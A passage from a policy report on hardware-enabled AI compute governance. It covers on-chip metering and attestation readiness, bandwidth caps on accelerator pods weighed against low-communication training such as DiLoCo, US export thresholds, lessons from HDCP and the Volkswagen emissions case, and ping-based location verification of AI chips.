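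Their preferred shortcut is to put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the scale-out network. Data centres can already swap these cards. Amazon, for instance, fits its own cards to Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which join 72 accelerators in one pod. The processor could also go in a server-management module with a standard electrical interface, which the NVL72 largely follows. Open standards clearly help here because they let someone other than Nvidia add hardware to an Nvidia system.

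The network card can monitor traffic between pods, but not the heaviest exchanges, which happen inside pods over the scale-up network. The management module is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. One solution is to enclose an entire pod and monitor only the data that leaves it. The interlock would then need to interpret only the scale-out protocol, which may well be Ethernet. But technicians could no longer open the enclosure to replace a failed accelerator, so the pod would need spares from the start.

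### How ready are these mechanisms?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates monitoring through hardware-enabled mechanisms "Low" on a three-point scale, meaning that it lacks working prototypes and important parts remain undefined. The paper gives the same rating to checking that new chips contain the mechanisms as specified, which a conformance test would have to do. Monitoring at the data-centre level, such as classifying workloads from external measurements, gets a "High" rating.

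Ansari's April 2026 ratings are similar but use a four-point scale. Ansari places both FlexHEG claims and on-chip counters among the mechanisms that still need research and development, a class defined as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari rates two kinds of attestation separately: building on the commercial attestation that cloud companies already use is a near-term engineering task, while attestation that could withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chip still requires research.

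These ratings apply to complete systems. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power consumption, but it is not on the data path. Physical security will probably take longer to achieve than metering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", partly because chipmakers do not appear to ask leading outside experts to attack their designs before release.

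Estimates of the time needed vary with the design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier AI development. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is unlikely given Ansari's ratings.

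Companies could adopt a reporting standard before all this is in place. They could agree now on what counts as an operation, use that definition with ordinary counters, and keep it when better meters arrive. The risk is that regulators would treat the early reports as more reliable than they were.

### On-board diagnostics and Volkswagen

Car regulators have already tried requiring standard reports from machines that manufacturers control. Starting with the 1988 model year, California's Air Resources Board required cars to monitor their own emission controls. Manufacturers used different connectors and fault codes, so mechanics needed different equipment for different brands. A second set of rules, OBD II, took effect in stages from the 1994 model year and covered new cars generally by 1996.

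The Board's rules took their technical details from standards written by SAE, the automotive engineers' professional body. SAE J1962 defined the connector, J1979 the messages and J2012 the fault codes. This succeeded by the usual measures of standardisation, since one inexpensive tool could now read any manufacturer's cars. AI chip governance can learn from this division of labour, in which the law made the feature compulsory and the standards made it uniform.

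Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that broke the emission limits, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015. The cars' software detected laboratory tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other signals. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

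The standard port did not reveal this. It could report fault codes, live readings such as engine speed, and whether the car had completed its self-checks. Those checks looked for broken parts, but the parts were working as programmed. At the time, California did not require cars to keep a running record of their nitrogen oxide emissions. Many US inspection programmes checked newer cars through the port instead of measuring their exhaust, so an affected car could pass.

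Attestation would not have exposed the fraud either, because the cars were running genuine, unaltered Volkswagen software. If Volkswagen had supplied the reference values, every car would have matched them. Most proposals for AI chips are designed to catch dishonest owners, on the assumption that the manufacturer is honest. The Volkswagen case shows that this assumption can fail when the company that writes the firmware also has a reason to misreport.

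Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted to the software the following year, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. California has since required new heavy-duty diesel engines to keep a record of their nitrogen oxide emissions, starting with the 2022 model year. This record adds data that the standard report lacked, but it still comes from equipment that the manufacturer installs and programs.

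### Checking the report from outside

An AI chip's activity can be checked with a measurement that does not rely on the chip's own meter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside the circuit to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted activities (idling and running a trained model), then tested whether it would flag training as abnormal. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five methods of disguising it. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

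The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate the 1,024 chips in the earlier example would produce about 116 false alarms an hour. The test also distinguished training from other activities without counting operations, so it could not have shown whether a declared training run crossed the threshold. It would be more useful for detecting training on a chip that its operator had declared idle.

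*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) takes another approach, in which a verifier sends the chip randomly generated matrices to multiply and measures how long the answer takes. The verifier can check the result with little computation, while an operator would struggle to produce it in time on a slower or more distant machine. This method avoids relying on the chip's counters but uses some of the chip's computing time.

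Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight treaty proposals and found that the four that included on-chip verification all included off-chip verification too. A standard report would make off-chip verification more useful, because it would commit the operator to a figure for a particular chip at a particular time, which an independent measurement could then contradict.

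## Can an interconnect standard limit the size of a cluster?

An interconnect standard could define a limit on cluster size that slows the exchange of data between accelerators once a group exceeds a permitted size. This would make the largest training runs impractical, whereas usage reports describe training only after it has happened. But developers have learned to train models over slow connections, so the limit would have to be much lower than the ones US officials have considered, and very low limits interfere with a data centre's ordinary traffic.

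### Capacity, fixed groups and licences

Every interconnect protocol has a maximum number of devices. UALink 1.0 allows 1,024 accelerators in a pod, which is the number of different addresses that ten bits can express. This limit is an engineering capacity. An owner can still join many full pods through a scale-out network, and the consortium can raise the limit in a later version. The limit would work as a rule only if the devices rejected connections beyond it and the owner could not change the setting.

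The simplest enforceable version is the fixed group, or fixed pod, described in the first section. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) asked for comments on a product containing, for example, up to 256 accelerators with their processors and network cards. The product's communication with outside devices would be capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove that it belonged to the group by signing with a private key held in a tamper-proof root of trust. The bureau could then exempt such products from its restrictions on advanced chips. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent and estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand. According to Ansari, no chip had a networking restriction of this kind as of April 2026.

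Fixed groups are awkward to maintain because accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

The alternative is an adjustable cap, which a regulator or other trusted body could set through a licence. Chips would check the licence periodically and cut off connections if the permitted number fell. This is more flexible, but the chips have to be able to count the accelerators in the cluster, which is hard. In one common way of merging results, the accelerators form a ring, and each sends data to one neighbour and receives data from another. Each accelerator has two neighbours whether the ring contains ten accelerators or 10,000, so limiting the number of direct partners per chip would not limit the size of the cluster. Network cards and switches have the same problem, because they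 generally have information only about the devices directly connected to them.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest solving this with encryption. Accelerators would encrypt everything they send, and the licensing body would control who received the keys. A chip without the group's keys could not read the data, even if it were plugged into the network. Chipmakers may add much of the necessary hardware anyway. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits for encrypting traffic over its PCI Express connection, and protecting a customer's data across several GPUs would probably require similar circuits on the NVLink ports.

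A common standard would matter here if a cluster contained chips from several makers, because the chips would all have to accept the same licences and exchange keys in the same way. If one company made all the accelerators in a cluster, it could design the whole system itself.

### What a slow link costs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. Each pod holds a full copy of the model and works on different training data. In each step, every pod computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. At two bytes per parameter, each pod's gradients take up 140 gigabytes. The pods have to average their gradients before starting the next step so that their copies stay identical.

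The formula from the first section gives the amount of data each of *n* pods has to send:

2(*n* − 1)/*n* × 140 gigabytes

With many pods, this approaches 280 gigabytes. A 900-gigabyte-per-second connection, the speed of one H100's NVLink, would carry it in 0.31 seconds. A 50-gigabyte-per-second connection, typical of a fast scale-out adapter, would take 5.6 seconds. If the calculations in each step took 10 seconds, training would take about 50 per cent longer with the slower connection.

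Now suppose the pods train separately for 500 steps before they synchronise. Synchronising over the slow connection still takes 5.6 seconds, but it happens once every 500 steps, so it adds an average of only about 0.011 seconds per step.

The example gives each pod a single outside connection, but real pods have many working in parallel. It assumes that calculation stops while data moves, although developers overlap the two where they can, and it ignores congestion. Nvidia's figure of 900 gigabytes per second counts both directions together, so sending alone would take about twice as long as the example suggests. None of this changes the comparison much. Two other assumptions matter more: that each pod has enough memory for a full copy of the model, and that synchronising so rarely does not make the model worse.

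### Training with rare synchronisation

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the groups combine their changes and continue from the result. In the original experiments, eight groups that synchronised every 500 steps produced models about as good as those from ordinary training, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters.

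Two papers from 2025 extended the method to larger models. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, by Douillard and colleagues, synchronised one part of the model at a time and compressed each number to four bits. For models with billions of parameters, this cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold while keeping quality similar. *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo*, by Charles and colleagues, tested models of up to 10 billion parameters. At that size, with up to four groups, the models' prediction error was within half a per cent of that of ordinary training, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

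However, Charles and colleagues mostly synchronised every 30 steps, not every 500. In the 70-billion-parameter example, synchronising every 30 steps over a 1-gigabyte-per-second connection would add about 9.3 seconds to each 10-second step, so BIS's suggested cap would nearly double the training time. That slowdown is substantial, but a determined government could use twice as many chips or wait twice as long.

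Developers have also used these methods outside the laboratory. Ansari mentions start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B*, a technical report from March 2026, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. According to the report, it performs competitively with models trained in a single data centre with similar or greater computation.

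The Covenant result is weaker evidence about frontier models than the model's size suggests. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. Comparing it with other developers' models also cannot show how much quality was lost through slow connections, because their data and training methods differed too. Nobody has publicly shown that infrequent synchronisation works for a frontier model, although the published trend gives little reason to expect it to fail suddenly at a larger size.

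*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that fixed groups may offer modest near-term benefits but that their long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable". That judgement is fair for caps around 1 gigabyte per second, but much lower caps are still a serious obstacle.

### How low the cap would have to be

A much lower cap is possible because running a finished model requires far less communication between pods than training one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the two for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, a pod would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step and receive as much. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 130 gigabytes per second in each direction. A pod of 72 GPUs that answers users' questions might produce 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At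 two bytes per token, that is only 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole pod, roughly 100,000 times less.

Scher and Thiergart worked out the theory in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it on two machines with two Nvidia A100s each, connected by ordinary Ethernet. Training models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the machines. Answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second was enough for all the permitted uses they tried, apart from the initial loading of the model, but would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

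They then trained the larger model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. The total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each synchronisation still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor detected easily. A simple monitor can therefore detect a simple version of DiLoCo, but it might miss versions like Streaming DiLoCo, which spread the traffic out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that training still made progress under DiLoCo, but they give no figures for model quality. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings.

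The 72-GPU pod in their calculation needs 1.4 megabytes per second, so a limit of 1 would be too low. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which describes a design the company has not yet built, proposes a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for a pod of that size. This would leave room for requests containing many images. The table below applies the caps to the 70-billion-parameter example, again with 10 seconds of calculation per step.

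| Cap on traffic leaving each pod | Time for one synchronisation | Training time if pods synchronise every step | Training time if pods synchronise every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s (no cap, fast adapter) | 5.6 seconds | 1.6 times the calculation time | 1.001 times |
| 1 GB/s (BIS, 2023) | 4.7 minutes | 29 times | 1.06 times |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 37 minutes | 225 times | 1.4 times |
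| 10 MB/s | 7.8 hours | 2,800 times | 6.6 times |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 3.2 days | 28,000 times | 57 times |

Every cap in the table would stop conventional training across pods. But BIS's cap would barely slow a developer who can synchronise every 500 steps without harming the model, and Lucid Computing's would lengthen that developer's training by less than half. Compressing the data to four bits, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would reduce the delays by another factor of four. To be a strong restraint by itself, a cap would need to be around 10 megabytes per second or lower, which is close to what a busy pod needs for legitimate use.

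Besides the bandwidth cap, Lucid Computing's design limits each pod's memory, because DiLoCo normally requires every pod to hold the whole model. Training takes about six to ten times as much memory as running the same model, since the chips have to store gradients and other working data. A pod with just enough memory to run today's largest models would therefore be far too small to train a model ten times larger. A router would also send users' requests to pods at random, so that an operator could not easily use the requests to pass data between particular pods.

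The memory limit protects only against models above a certain size. The pod in Lucid Computing's design has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. With a common training method that needs about 16 bytes per parameter, it could hold the working data for a model of about 840 billion parameters, which is larger than DeepSeek-R1. A full UALink pod of 1,024 accelerators with the same memory per chip could hold the data for a model of about 12 trillion parameters. The standard's capacity therefore matters to regulators because it determines how large a group a manufacturer could build at full speed, though it isn't a limit on cluster size. A permitted group would have to be much smaller than a full UALink pod.

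A fixed group of chips can also train a model on its own, given enough time. At 40 per cent utilisation, 256 H100s would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips perform more than twice as many operations per second, so they would take less than a year and a half. A regulator that expressed the limit as a number of chips would have to keep reducing it as chips improved.

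Bandwidth caps may restrain reinforcement learning much less than some other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which requires little communication between pods. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet in 2025. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning to future work and warn that a cap may not work against it. This is a large gap, because developers now use reinforcement learning to add many of their models' most advanced abilities.

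### The 600-gigabyte threshold

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried once before to restrict AI chips by the speed of their connections. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, set two conditions for its main restriction on advanced chips sold to China. One was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. As ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains, this was the total rate across all of a chip's inputs and outputs except its connections to volatile memory, the fast memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A lower tier of controls used a rate of 150 gigabytes per second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*.

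The other condition was a processing score of at least 4,800. To calculate the score, an exporter multiplied the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it was processing. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its NVLink connections ran at 600 gigabytes per second. It met both conditions, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to Chinese customers.

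The restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but NVLink connections of only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it introduced the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

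Slower links did not prevent Chinese companies from training large models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, on which it based DeepSeek-R1, with 2,048 H800s. According to its December 2024 technical report, engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 main processing units to manage communication and arranged the calculations so that data could move while they ran. The H800's restriction made the engineers' work harder, but they would have had strong reasons to make training more efficient even without it.

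The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer rate from the main restriction in October 2023. Its press release for the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS adds that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It doesn't name the A800 or H800, though both fit the description. In the same document, BIS tells one commenter that it is keeping the transfer rate, but the new criteria do not include it.

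Under the new criteria, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its processing score was 4,800 or more, however slow its connections. A chip with a lower score needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS explained that without this test, a buyer could get round the rule by combining more small chips. In effect, the agency now assumed that buyers would find a way to connect their chips, and it concentrated on processing power.

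This history is evidence against speed thresholds, but weaker evidence against fixed groups of accelerators. The 2022 rule limited each chip's top link speed, and Nvidia could comply by cutting the A100's by a third. Under BIS's 2023 proposal, 256 accelerators would share 1 gigabyte per second, or about 4 megabytes per second each, which is about 150,000 times less than the A100's 600 gigabytes per second. BIS made this proposal in the same document that removed the earlier threshold, so it had evidently not given up on controlling connections.

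US officials also used network speed to identify large clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The network criterion made sense for conventional training, but low-communication methods would let a developer combine clusters over much slower connections.

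### Lessons from video copy protection

An existing standard, HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), counts connected devices and stops working if there are too many. Intel developed it to encrypt video on its way from a player to a screen. The blogger struct (2024) compares hardware-enabled governance to digital rights management, the technology that restricts the copying of films and music, and HDCP is the closest case.

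HDCP solves the counting problem that a ring of accelerators creates. A device in the middle of a chain, such as a home-cinema receiver, collects the identity number of every device connected beyond it and passes the list back to the player. In the original version, the player will not send protected video if the list contains more than 127 devices or the chain is more than seven levels deep. Version 2 reduced these limits to 32 devices and four levels. A cluster-size limit could work similarly, but accelerators exchange data in many directions and have no single player at the top, so each group would need some other trusted device to keep the list.

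Anyone can read the HDCP specification, but its owner, an Intel subsidiary called Digital Content Protection, controls who can make working products. Manufacturers need secret keys, which they get from the company by signing a licence that sets design rules for their products. If someone copies the keys from a genuine device into unlicensed ones, the company can put that device's number on a revocation list. New film discs carry the list to players, which then stop working with any device on it.

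In September 2010 an unknown person published HDCP's master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Digital Content Protection had used this key to generate the keys for every device. Anyone who had it could create valid keys for devices that had never existed, so a list of revoked devices no longer offered much protection. Researchers had warned in 2001 that someone could work out the master key from the keys of about 40 devices. Version 2, released in 2008, used a stronger design, but much of the equipment in people's homes still depended on the first version.

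An interconnect standard for accelerators could avoid this mistake by having each chip generate its own secret key, so that an attacker would have no master secret to reconstruct. An attacker who extracted one chip's key could impersonate only that chip, and the licensing body could revoke the key. But somebody would still have to guard the keys that sign the certificates and licences. In a standard with many manufacturers, every chip would have to trust certificates from all of them, so one careless company could endanger the whole system.

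An owner who wanted to exceed a cluster-size limit would also need to keep large amounts of data moving between groups of chips for weeks or months, whereas once one person has copied a film, others can share the copy without breaking HDCP again. This difference favours the regulator, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups, so the owner might not have to defeat the protection on every chip.

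Manufacturers accepted HDCP's terms because film studios would not release high-quality video to unprotected equipment. Accelerator makers have no such commercial reason to build in a cluster-size limit. BIS's proposed exemption would have given them one by letting them export otherwise restricted chips that had the limit.

### Defining a cap on a shared network

If NVLink or UALink connects the accelerators within a pod, a rule could allow full speed through those ports and cap the speed of all others. That distinction becomes harder to write into a rule as manufacturers turn to Ethernet inside the pod, because the same type of port, cable and switch may carry gradients within a permitted group, gradients between groups, or traffic unrelated to training. The rule would have to define the group by its members' keys or its physical boundary instead of by protocol.

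Export rules have generally not covered network equipment. In 2023 a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about router and switch parts that exceeded the performance limits for AI chips. BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch as a computer. Under these rules, an accelerator with Ethernet ports would still count as an advanced chip, but a switch connecting thousands of them would not.

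A pod's external traffic also includes models being loaded, as well as gradients and answers to users. Loading the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take 39 hours at 1 megabyte per second, and about 19 minutes under Lucid Computing's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the inspector trusts. Limiting traffic in only one direction, as BIS's proposal would have permitted, could also help. A cap on outgoing data would slow training, because gradients must travel both ways, but it would not delay loading a model, which only has to enter the pod.

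Scientific computing is a harder case. A weather simulation divided among many accelerators may also need to exchange data constantly, so a cap that blocks AI training could block the simulation too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any workloads like this. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training but allow legitimate high-performance computing. O'Gara and colleagues also ask how restrictions in network equipment could avoid harming its other uses.

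But ordinary Ethernet makes it much easier to put the cap outside the chip. Lucid Computing's design uses standard network equipment at the boundary of each pod. Two governments that distrusted each other could each supply a device, and traffic would have to pass through both. Neither would need a chipmaker to redesign its accelerators or explain a proprietary protocol. Another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network cards, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Ansari therefore rates outside limits on cluster size as near-term engineering, well ahead of limits built into the chip.

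An external cap only works if inspectors can check the building. They would have to confirm that all the pod's connections pass through the limiting device, with no hidden cables or wireless links. This could suit a treaty with regular inspections or a domestic regulator with access to data centres. It would be of little use for chips sold to a country that does not admit inspectors, because the buyer could leave out the limiting device. For those exports, the cap would have to be built into the accelerator, which would need a reliable way to identify the devices in its group on a shared Ethernet network.

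## Does verifying a chip's location need a common standard?

A location check can work without a common standard because it involves only one chip and the servers that test it. By contrast, chips from different makers would have to read one another's logs in a flexHEG system and exchange keys under a cluster-size limit. Regulators still need a common definition of a passing check and a trustworthy record of the result. A shared protocol becomes more valuable if one body runs the checks for every manufacturer.

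### How a timing check works

The timing check outlined in the first section is called ping-based location verification. A trusted organisation runs landmark servers at known places. Each landmark sends the chip a new random number, times the signed reply and checks the signature.

The elapsed time is the round-trip time, or RTT. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark must satisfy:

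*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels both ways. Light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass fibre, so if the round trip takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit to 1,200 kilometres. The 800-kilometre limit assumes that the message travelled through ordinary fibre all the way. The 1,200-kilometre limit is safer, because radio signals and signals in some newer kinds of fibre travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

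Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell chips to a data centre in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, because a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds.

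Real replies are slower than the formula's ideal because cables rarely run straight, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the safer limit. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, since queues can lengthen a round trip but no signal can travel faster than light. Several landmarks can also test the same chip, which must then lie where all their circles overlap.

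An owner can delay a reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, the owner would have to make the reply arrive sooner. A relay in Singapore would not help, because it would have to forward the landmark's random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature. The owner cannot prepare the signature in advance, because each check uses a new random number.

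This protection applies to the limit, not to an estimate of the chip's position. Some location systems estimate the most likely position by comparing delays with typical internet speeds, and an owner can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. A regulator could use the estimate to decide where to send an inspector, but only the limit proves that a chip is inside a given area.

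### What could defeat it

The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key and put it in a small computer near the landmark, that computer could respond promptly while the chip was in another country. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know how well it worked on many thousands of nearly identical chips, and after years of wear.

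A landmark that reports false reply times is just as dangerous. If the landmark in Singapore falsely reported a fast reply, accurate reports from landmarks elsewhere might not reveal the deception, because the chip's slower replies to them would produce circles large enough to include Singapore. The verifier should therefore require fast replies to at least two nearby landmarks under separate control.

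The check also cannot locate a chip that does not reply. The chip may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, under repair or on a network that blocks outside connections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, treats timing checks as a first line of detection and notes that they reveal little about chips that are being shipped or stored. A smuggler could divert a chip at either stage, before it is installed.

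Even with an accurate location, a regulator may not know who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer that rents such a chip over the internet can use it without moving it.

### CSET's comparison of the alternatives

The most detailed study of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The methods have drawn interest because of the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is uncertain because researchers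 must infer the total from the cases investigators have found.

The study compares five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which an inspector visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, timing checks, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

CSET judged location-verification methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, can be far more precise than a timing check, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) finds it easier to falsify.

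The researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing checks. Because this result held across so many assumptions, it is strong evidence about relative cost. It is weaker evidence about how many smuggled chips either method would find in practice, because nobody knows how much smuggling there is or how smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is "unknowable".

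CSET describes the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial". In 2024 IAPS estimated that setting up a timing system would cost less than $1 million, but landmark servers are only part of the expense. Somebody also has to write the firmware, keep a record of where each chip belongs and investigate any that fail the check. Investigations could be the hardest part to pay for, because BIS's resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

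CSET's study estimates the number of landmarks at 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's critical response, *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). If 500 were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be one for every 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. Good accuracy therefore depends on placing them near data centres and sensitive borders. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to identify the country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

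Ordinary software, firmware or dedicated hardware could sign the chip's reply. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware is the most secure, but it would leave out the chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, which manufacturers can update. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, expects that Nvidia could write the update without much work.

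R Street Institute objects that this would open a new route for attacks on the part of the chip that protects customers' data. It also warns that attackers could overload the landmarks or interfere with their timings. The concern about new firmware is reasonable, since any code that handles outside messages may contain mistakes. But R Street Institute goes too far in arguing that a network path would defeat the purpose of the chip's secure area, because cloud customers already exchange messages with that area during remote attestation. The server's ordinary software can relay the messages, so the landmark never needs direct access to the chip. Each extra step does slow the reply, which widens the circle within which the chip could be.

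CSET recommends that BIS begin by letting each company use any method that meets the four criteria. After a test period, BIS could require the best one or continue to allow several. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Otherwise this duty could pass to the smuggler along with the chip. The organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers to have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

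### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it designed mainly to help customers look after their equipment. An operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the tool monitors several things, including power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the condition of network links. The program's source code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

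The service also uses attestation to check each GPU's identity and firmware, daily or whenever the operator asks. Another Nvidia service verifies the results. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chips, since Transformer reports a demonstration of timing checks on H100s.

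How Fleet Intelligence establishes location is less clear. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators assign machines to "compute zones", which can represent data centres, states or countries. A new machine is listed as "Unassigned" until the operator chooses a zone, so the zone is self-reported. The guide describes no timing test, but Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the software measures message travel times between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, and can estimate location about as precisely as ordinary internet services do.

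In a ping-based check as CSET describes it, the chip's signature has to be part of the timed reply. If a program on the server answered the timing test and the GPU signed its firmware measurements separately, the results would show where the server was and that the GPU was genuine, but not that the GPU was in that server.

Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as optional, saying that customers would install it themselves and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool would let them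 verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI data cited earlier, though the total includes other companies' chips. Smugglers are thought to have taken more than four times as many chips to China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin, which models it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

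Some of Nvidia's partners have a reason to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive whose company serves customers in Malaysia. The executive worried about delays for honest buyers, but would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped get approval.

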